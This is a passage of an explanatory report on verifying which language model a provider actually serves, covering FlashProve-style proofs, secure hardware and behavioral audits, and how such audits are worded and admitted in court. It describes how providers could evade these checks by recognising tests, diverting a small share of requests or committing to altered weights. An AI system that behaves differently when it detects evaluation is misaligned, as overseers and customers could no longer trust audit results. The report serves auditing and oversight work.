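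Even so, progress has been rapid. An earlier open-source system, VerInf, took about 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens for the same model on a smaller machine, and produced a 93.6-gigabyte proof. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still put such proofs at thousands of times the cost of normal inference. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that Anthropic calls FlashProve "intermediate progress".

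The customer also has to trust the program that checks the proofs. Anthropic's team wrote a machine-checked argument that a slow reference version accepts only valid statements, and the fast version gave the same results on every test proof. But Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code match. The program that creates the proofs hasn't been formally verified. A bug there shouldn't make a sound checker accept a false proof, but it could leak information about the weights.

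### Whom the customer has to trust

| Method | What a pass shows | What the customer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral comparison | The test found no difference it could detect | The reference, and that the provider didn't recognize the test |
| Token-DiFR | The tokens are those the claimed model would have chosen, allowing for rounding | Whoever holds the reference weights and reruns the replies |
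| TopLoc and Activation-DiFR | The claimed model processed the text | Whoever holds the reference weights and reruns the replies |
| Secure hardware | A genuine chip loaded the approved code and weights | The chip maker, the machine's physical security and whoever inspected the code |
| FlashProve | The committed weights lead to this output | The cryptography and the program that checks the proof |

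Token-DiFR is probably the best choice for an open model because it adds little overhead and customers can run it themselves. For a secret model, secure hardware has low enough overhead to cover all traffic, while proofs are better suited to spot checks.

Spot checks are practical because FlashProve creates its proofs after the reply. A customer can save the replies and later choose at random which ones the provider has to prove, so the provider can't know in advance which requests are safe to divert. For a service with a million similar requests, 299 proofs would add 2% to 3% to the service's computing time and would have a 95% chance of including at least one diverted reply if 1% of replies were diverted. The customer has to treat a missing proof as a failure. The provider has to serve the model with the same arithmetic that the proof uses, or a reply from the correct model could fail because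 of rounding.

Checking afterwards has a drawback too, because if an attacker has tampered with the service, the customer may act on a malicious reply before discovering that it has no valid proof.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A commitment doesn't reveal what the weights are. A provider could commit to a distilled copy, advertise it under the original's name and still prove that every reply came from the committed weights. A government that tested the model before release therefore needs to know whether the commitment refers to the weights it tested.

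The simplest solution is to ask for proofs during the evaluation and record the commitment to the weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed packaging such proofs with a model's test results, so that readers can confirm that one fixed set of private weights produced the scores. Customers can then check that the replies they receive come with proofs for the same weights.

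However, services that use the same weights can still differ. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards, so a proof that covers only the weights can't distinguish them. A hidden system prompt is easier to detect because the customer checks the proof against the prompt they sent, and the proof should fail if the provider secretly added text.

Valid proofs can't show that the provider provided proofs for all its responses. It might offer proofs to some customers and serve a cheaper model to the rest. Regulators could also use proofs to check that a company's chips are answering requests rather than training a stronger model, but 孙 points out that the proofs can't rule out other training at the same time.

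### Where behavioral comparison can help

Suppose a government tested a model at 16-bit precision and the provider serves a 4-bit version. The commitments to the two sets of weights will differ even if the provider is honest. A behavioral test can measure whether the 4-bit version answers as accurately and refuses the same harmful requests, but it can't establish that the 4-bit weights came from the 16-bit ones. Proofs make the behavioral comparison harder to cheat, because the provider can't use one model for the evaluator and another for customers under the same commitment.

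Proved replies can also serve as the reference for a secret model. Without proofs, an auditor checking a developer's own endpoint can only compare it with its past behavior. With them, the auditor can collect replies proved to have come from the committed weights and compare them with replies to customers who don't get proofs. Because of FlashProve's limits, the test has to use short replies at temperature zero, which would suit KBF's short factual questions.

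This comparison would probably catch a provider that swapped the model for every request from customers whose replies aren't proved. It would probably not catch a swap on a small share of those requests, which KBF often misses. To catch a 1% share reliably, the auditor would need proofs or reruns of randomly chosen replies to those customers.

Behavioral tests are also poor at finding rare changes built into the weights, such as fine-tuning that worsens the answers to one request in 3,000. If the provider committed to the altered weights, every reply would still carry a valid proof. A government that had recorded the original commitment would see at once that the weights had changed, but not how the change affected the model's replies.

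## Presenting the result to a court or regulator

An auditor who claims more than the evidence supports gives the provider's lawyers an easy target, so the wording of the report matters before any legal question comes up. Suppose the *API-TAIL* test has flagged an endpoint for Qwen3.8-27B after 200 long replies, and the auditor has calculated the likelihood ratio of 44 from the earlier example. The report could put the finding in three ways:

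1. "The replies do not fit Qwen3.8-27B under any of the 19 configurations considered."
2. "This result is about 44 times as probable if Qwen3.6-27B answered 5% to 25% of the requests as it is if Qwen3.8-27B answered them all."
3. "Qwen3.6-27B answered some of the requests."

### What each wording needs

The first version requires a genuine reference, a list of legitimate configurations, a threshold fixed in advance and a measured false-alarm rate, but not a suspected substitute. It is the hardest to challenge, but it leaves the court to work out why the replies don't match the reference.

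The second version also requires a named rival, the test's measured power against that rival, and the auditor's assumptions about how many requests were diverted. European forensic scientists recommend this form. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI, 2015) published a guideline for reports that weigh findings against two competing propositions. According to slides on NIST's website that summarize the guideline, the expert gives the value of the findings and offers no opinion on which proposition is true. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) gives a typical opening, "the findings of the analysis are much more probable". The institute has worked this way since 2010.

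The third version is an opinion about the proposition itself. To justify it, an auditor would need prior odds and a reason to exclude every other model, including unreleased ones. The model's replies alone will rarely provide this, but records can. For example, when Together AI wrote in its changelog that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another, an auditor could fairly state as fact that the other model was answering. A fingerprint match without such a record belongs in the second version because, as Zhang and colleagues write, a match "supports but does not prove" which model is running.

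An international standard, ISO 21043, now covers this kind of report. Part 4, published in June 2025 (ISO, 2025), applies to every forensic discipline, whether the expert relies on personal judgment or a statistical model. According to ISO, Part 5 requires reports to be complete, unambiguous and impartial, and it also covers the review of case records. An auditor following Part 5 would have to mention any tests that the endpoint passed.

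### Putting a likelihood ratio into words

Many laboratories translate likelihood ratios into phrases. *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory* (Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues, 2016) notes that ENFSI recommends the ratio itself and mentions a verbal scale only as a possibility. SWGDAM, a working group of DNA analysts in the US and Canada, describes such scales as conventions reached by consensus. The table compares ENFSI's example with the scale SWGDAM recommended in 2018.

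| Likelihood ratio | ENFSI's example | SWGDAM, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | Weak support | Limited support |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate support | Limited support |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong support | Moderate support |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong support | Moderate support |
| 10,000 to 1 million | Very strong support | Strong support |
| Over 1 million | Extremely strong support | Very strong support |

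The auditor's likelihood ratio of 44 is "moderate" on one scale and "limited" on the other. "Moderate" can mean anything from 10 to nearly 10,000, depending on the scale. Lund and Iyer add that people cannot multiply prior odds by a verbal label. The auditor should therefore always report the number and name the scale.

If the ratio depends heavily on the assumptions, the auditor can give a range. The University of Dundee's *Communicating uncertainty* gives an example in which the fibers recovered provide "between 10 to 100 times more support" for one room than for another. For the Qwen audit, the range would be 4 to 490, or weak to moderately strong support on ENFSI's scale. A range this wide is awkward to read out in court, but a single adjective would hide how much the ratio varies with the assumptions.

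### Frye and Daubert

In the United States, a judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert. The older test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court excluded evidence from an early lie detector based on blood pressure because the technique had not gained general acceptance in its field. New York and several other states still use this test. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court replaced it in federal courts with a broader inquiry, and most states have adopted something similar. Under *Daubert*, judges usually consider five factors, and none is decisive alone.

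Model audit methods are easy to test because anyone can rent a machine, install a known model and see whether the method identifies it. This is far easier than staging realistic crime scenes to test a forensic method. But the judge should ask whether anyone has tested the audit method on the model in dispute, because a test's power can fall sharply from one model release to the next.

**Peer review and publication.** Model Equality Testing and LLMmap both appeared at established conferences. Publication lets other researchers look for flaws, as *AgentProv* did with two of the older tests. Researchers have had little time to examine methods from the second half of 2026 in this way.

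The judge needs an error rate measured on honest endpoints, rather than the 5% limit that a threshold is designed to guarantee. The expert should also give the measured rate's upper bound, which was about 11% for the largest set of endpoints described earlier.

**Standards controlling how the expert uses the method.** ISO 21043 covers every forensic discipline, so it doesn't specify which prompts an auditor should send or which temperatures to accept. For now, the best substitute is a protocol that the auditor wrote and dated before collecting any replies.

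Whether an audit's method counts as generally accepted depends on how broadly the judge defines it. Statisticians have accepted two-sample tests for decades, but the particular prompts, scores and lists of configurations are new. A provider's lawyer could also cite Cai and colleagues, who found no text-only method reliable against every kind of provider they simulated, or Anthropic, which called judging a model by its output "unreliable". A court would be most likely to exclude an audit under *Frye*, where general acceptance is the only factor.

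### Rule 702 after the 2023 amendment

Federal judges apply *Daubert* through Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Since December 2023, the party offering an expert has had to show that the testimony more likely than not will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and applies reliable principles and methods reliably to the case. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, explains that many courts had been leaving these requirements to the jury. In its note to the amendment, the committee also tells forensic experts to avoid claiming absolute certainty if their method is subjective.

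The "more likely than not" standard applies here to whether the testimony meets the four requirements, not to whether the provider cheated. A careful audit with a likelihood ratio of 4 could therefore be admissible even though a careless one with a ratio of 4,000 might not be.

An audit is most likely to fail the last requirement. An expert may use a sound method but apply it badly, for example by collecting the reference replies days after the endpoint's replies, or by quoting an error rate from an older release. The third wording would probably fail this requirement too, because the test measures how well the replies fit one model, but the expert would be testifying that another model wrote them.

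### Proving that the saved replies are real

The auditor also has to show that the endpoint sent the replies in the file. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate an item with evidence "describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result". For an audit, that would mean explaining the program that sent the prompts and saved the replies.

Parties rarely rely on this rule. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, found only 19 federal opinions that discussed it between January 2020 and April 2026. The party offering the evidence had used the rule in only two of them. Thirteen of the 19 mentioned a simpler route, testimony from a witness who knows how the item came about. An auditor can usually be that witness. But in one of the 19 cases, a court in Mississippi refused to accept tracking data from a UPS truck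 on certificates alone, because the certificates didn't address the system's accuracy. The auditor should therefore be ready to explain how the collection software works and how they checked it.

A provider might also claim that the auditor made up the replies, which is easy to do with a language model. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a working draft of a new Rule 901(c) for such disputes. The provider would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI had fabricated the replies. The auditor would then have to persuade the judge that they were more likely than not authentic, and a witness's word would not ordinarily be enough. Inconsistent timestamps, missing original files and gaps in custody could support the provider's claim. Sending a checksum of each day's replies to an independent party would help the auditor rebut it.

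Authenticating other evidence can also depend on identifying the model. According to 商傳媒, a lawyer who relies on output from an AI service that routes requests may be unable to establish which model, version or precision produced the output. The article describes this as a break in the chain of evidence under Rule 901(b)(9) and a similar Indian law. That overstates the effect of the US rule, which is one of several ways to authenticate an item, but the lawyer would have trouble showing that an unidentified system gives accurate results.

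### A printout without an expert

Zhang and colleagues report that independent websites now offer to test whether a service has substituted a model. A customer could run such a test, print the result "closest match: GLM-4-9B" and bring it to court without an expert. Rule 702 covers AI that an expert relies on, but it doesn't clearly cover a result presented by someone who only ran the test.

The Advisory Committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The first version, published for comment in August 2025, applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. According to the law firm Proskauer, the Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered such evidence, while the American Association for Justice feared the new rule would apply to routine material such as location data. Other critics expected the cost of experts to favor wealthy litigants.

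In May 2026, the committee decided not to recommend the rule yet and revised it. The new draft covers only products of artificial intelligence. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, allows other proof in exceptional circumstances, and requires notice to the other side. The changes are large enough that the committee would have to publish the draft for comment again. The Texas Law Review essay gives December 2029 as the earliest date the rule could take effect.

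The narrower draft defines AI as a system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it would probably cover LLMmap's neural network. An audit program that only counts differing answers and calculates a p-value fits that definition less clearly, although the first draft would probably have covered it.

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin has proposed extending the hearsay rule to statements by AI, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). The rule generally stops witnesses from repeating someone else's statement to prove that what it asserts is true. Under his proposal, a customer's testimony that the endpoint returned "I am Claude Haiku" would be hearsay if offered to prove the model's identity. Twenty replies of "42" to a request for a random number would not be hearsay, because they contain no assertion about which model produced them.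 This distinction suits audits, since a model's statements about its own identity are often wrong.

### Secret prompts and the Pickett case

Auditors keep some prompts private so that providers can't prepare for them, but a company accused of substitution has a strong claim to see how the auditor tested it.

A New Jersey appeals court faced a similar conflict in *State v. Pickett* (2021). Prosecutors in a murder case relied on TrueAllele, a commercial program that calculates likelihood ratios for mixtures of several people's DNA. The defense asked to inspect its source code, about 170,000 lines, before the hearing on whether the evidence was reliable enough to admit. The developer objected that the code was a trade secret, and the trial judge refused the request. The appeals court reversed and ordered disclosure under a protective order, which limits who may see the code and how they may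 use it. The court considered whether the request had a rational basis, how specific it was, how well the court could protect the developer's property, and any other factors particular to the case.

Disclosure puts less at risk for an auditor than it did for TrueAllele's developer, which can't replace its source code after a leak, because the auditor can hand over the prompts used in one audit and write new ones for the next. The provider's experts should also get the raw replies, the scoring program, the list of configurations and the results of any tests the auditor ran but didn't report. The saved replies are especially important if the reference came from another company's endpoint, because that endpoint may have changed and nobody could collect the same sample again.

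If a provider's defense relies on its secret weights or routing software, the customer could also ask to have its own expert inspect them under similar terms. But *Pickett* concerned a defendant facing a murder charge, and courts may grant less access to a business in a contract dispute.

### England and R v T

English judges have been warier of likelihood ratios. In *R v T* (2010), the Court of Appeal reviewed a murder conviction that rested partly on marks from Nike trainers. In his notes, the expert estimated that one shoe in five had the same sole pattern, one in ten the same size and one in two similar wear. He multiplied 5 × 10 × 2 to get a ratio of 100, but didn't include the calculation in his report. He told the jury that there was a moderate degree of scientific support for the view that the defendant's shoes had made the marks.

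The court quashed the conviction. It held that experts should not use likelihood ratios or Bayes' theorem outside DNA evidence and possibly other fields with a firm statistical base. The figures on shoes were too uncertain for such calculations, and the judges preferred an expert to say that a shoe "could have made" a mark.

The following year, a group of forensic scientists and statisticians published a statement of protest, arguing that the court had confused a way of reasoning with the possession of a database. An expert who says "moderate support" from experience is still judging how common such shoes are, and the jury can't check that judgment if the expert leaves out the numbers. The phrase "could have made" is worse, because it is equally true of a shoe owned by one person in two and a shoe owned by one in a million. The critics' logic was right, and practice has since moved closer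 to their position. The University of Dundee reports that the Forensic Science Regulator and ENFSI now agree that experts should report a likelihood ratio, a range of ratios or an equivalent phrase.

The court was right, however, to complain about the hidden calculation. An auditor can collect better data than the shoe expert could, because nobody could survey every pair of trainers in England, but an auditor can ask each available rival model the same question a thousand times. The auditor still has to use judgment in choosing the rivals and their weights, and an English court might well object to that. The report should include the whole calculation, along with a version that considers each rival separately.

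### Contracts, consumers and crimes

The standard of proof depends on the kind of case. A likelihood ratio of 44 raises the customer's prior probability of substitution from 1% to 31%, or from 10% to 83%.

A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and for fraud the prosecution must also prove intent. Even at 83%, the audit falls well short of that standard of proof, and it doesn't address intent.

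In a contract dispute, the customer generally has to show only that the provider more likely than not broke its promise, whatever its motive. At 83%, the audit would be enough if the judge accepted the prior and the contract promised that particular model, which it may not. 商傳媒 reports that AI access usually counts as a service, which makes the warranties that the law attaches to goods hard to apply, so the customer depends on the wording of the contract. A clause that names the model, its precision and any permitted fallbacks would help the customer more than a better statistical test.

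A lawsuit also gives the customer access to better evidence, because each side can demand relevant documents from the other. The customer could ask for routing logs, checksums of the weights on the servers and, from a reseller, invoices. If a reseller sold ten million replies from GPT-5 but bought only two million from OpenAI, the invoices would be stronger evidence than another thousand prompts. In such a case, the audit may mainly serve to justify the request for documents.

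Consumer-protection law in the US doesn't require proof of intent either. The Federal Trade Commission treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. According to 商傳媒, this could cover a provider that buries a substitution in its documentation and makes the inferior option the default. The Commission also expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. A provider that advertises a model by name can therefore be asked for its own evidence that this model was answering.

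Regulators can start investigating on much weaker evidence than a court needs to convict or award damages. The Commission can demand documents during an investigation, before it has proved anything. A 31% chance of a substitution that affects thousands of customers seems a good enough reason to demand them. Unofficial resellers are harder to reach. Of the 17 that Zhang and colleagues found, only one had a valid corporate registration, so a regulator might have nobody to send the demand to.

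### Powers to check a developer's model

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, stronger powers over developers of general-purpose models. Under Article 91, it can require documents and information. If those are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For the evaluation, it can request access through the model's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act, the Commission can use these powers from August 2, 2026.

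These powers could establish which model is deployed, but the Act doesn't create a routine check. The technical documentation it requires includes the model's architecture and number of weights, which a fine-tuned copy would share with the original, but the Act doesn't list a checksum among the required items. If the AI Office tested the model only through the programming interface, the developer could recognize the test, just as it could recognize an outside auditor's. Requesting checksums of the weights on the machines that serve the public would be more informative.

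The powers also don't cover resellers that only forward requests, the most common setting for suspected substitution, because these resellers don't develop the models they sell. Their customers in the EU would have to rely on contract law or on the rules against misleading commercial practices, which national authorities enforce.

In the US, the testing agreements and the June 2026 order described earlier are voluntary. Any law that made a model's release depend on approval would have to define what the government had approved. The developer could change the weights and keep the name if the approval specified only "Fable 5", or remove the safeguards if it covered only the weights. A useful approval would include a cryptographic commitment to the weights, such as the one FlashProve uses, along with the system prompt, the safeguards, and a list of which changes require a new test.

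商傳媒 reports a similar proposal from industry and legal experts. Each reply would carry a hardware-signed statement identifying the model, its precision, and the checksums of its weights and system prompt. A court could then start from that record, and behavioral tests would matter mainly where it was missing or in doubt.

### Should courts admit these audits now?

The main argument for admitting a customer's tests is that the provider has the records of which model answered, while the customer has only the replies. If judges exclude these tests until the science matures, providers that keep poor logs or refuse to share them will benefit. The law also doesn't require perfect methods. A jury can weigh an audit with a published false-alarm rate better than an experienced user's testimony that the replies "felt different". If the audit is wrong, an honest provider can often rebut it easily with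 its logs, whereas an innocent person whose shoes resemble a burglar's has no such records.

A likelihood ratio may reflect the expert's choices as much as the evidence. Lund and Iyer extend this objection to error rates, since someone has to choose which test cases resemble the case in court. In a model audit, someone has to choose which honest endpoints resemble the defendant's, and even a default penalty can cause false alarms. Audits also cost so little that a customer can run several and show the court only the one that the provider failed. Jurors may also take "mismatch" to mean "fraud".

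These objections are strong enough to keep the third wording out of court unless records support it. In civil cases, they don't justify excluding the first two if the expert discloses every test, reports a false-alarm rate measured on similar endpoints and shows how the ratio changes with the assumptions. In a criminal trial, where a false accusation does much more harm, an audit is better used to obtain a warrant or a subpoena for the provider's logs than to prove substitution.

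A judge who doubts both sides' experts can appoint a neutral one to repeat the audit. But the repeat tests only the model running on the new date, and a provider that knows about the lawsuit has had time to switch back. The expert would also need to rescore the original replies, so the customer should have someone independent collect those replies, or witness their collection, before complaining.
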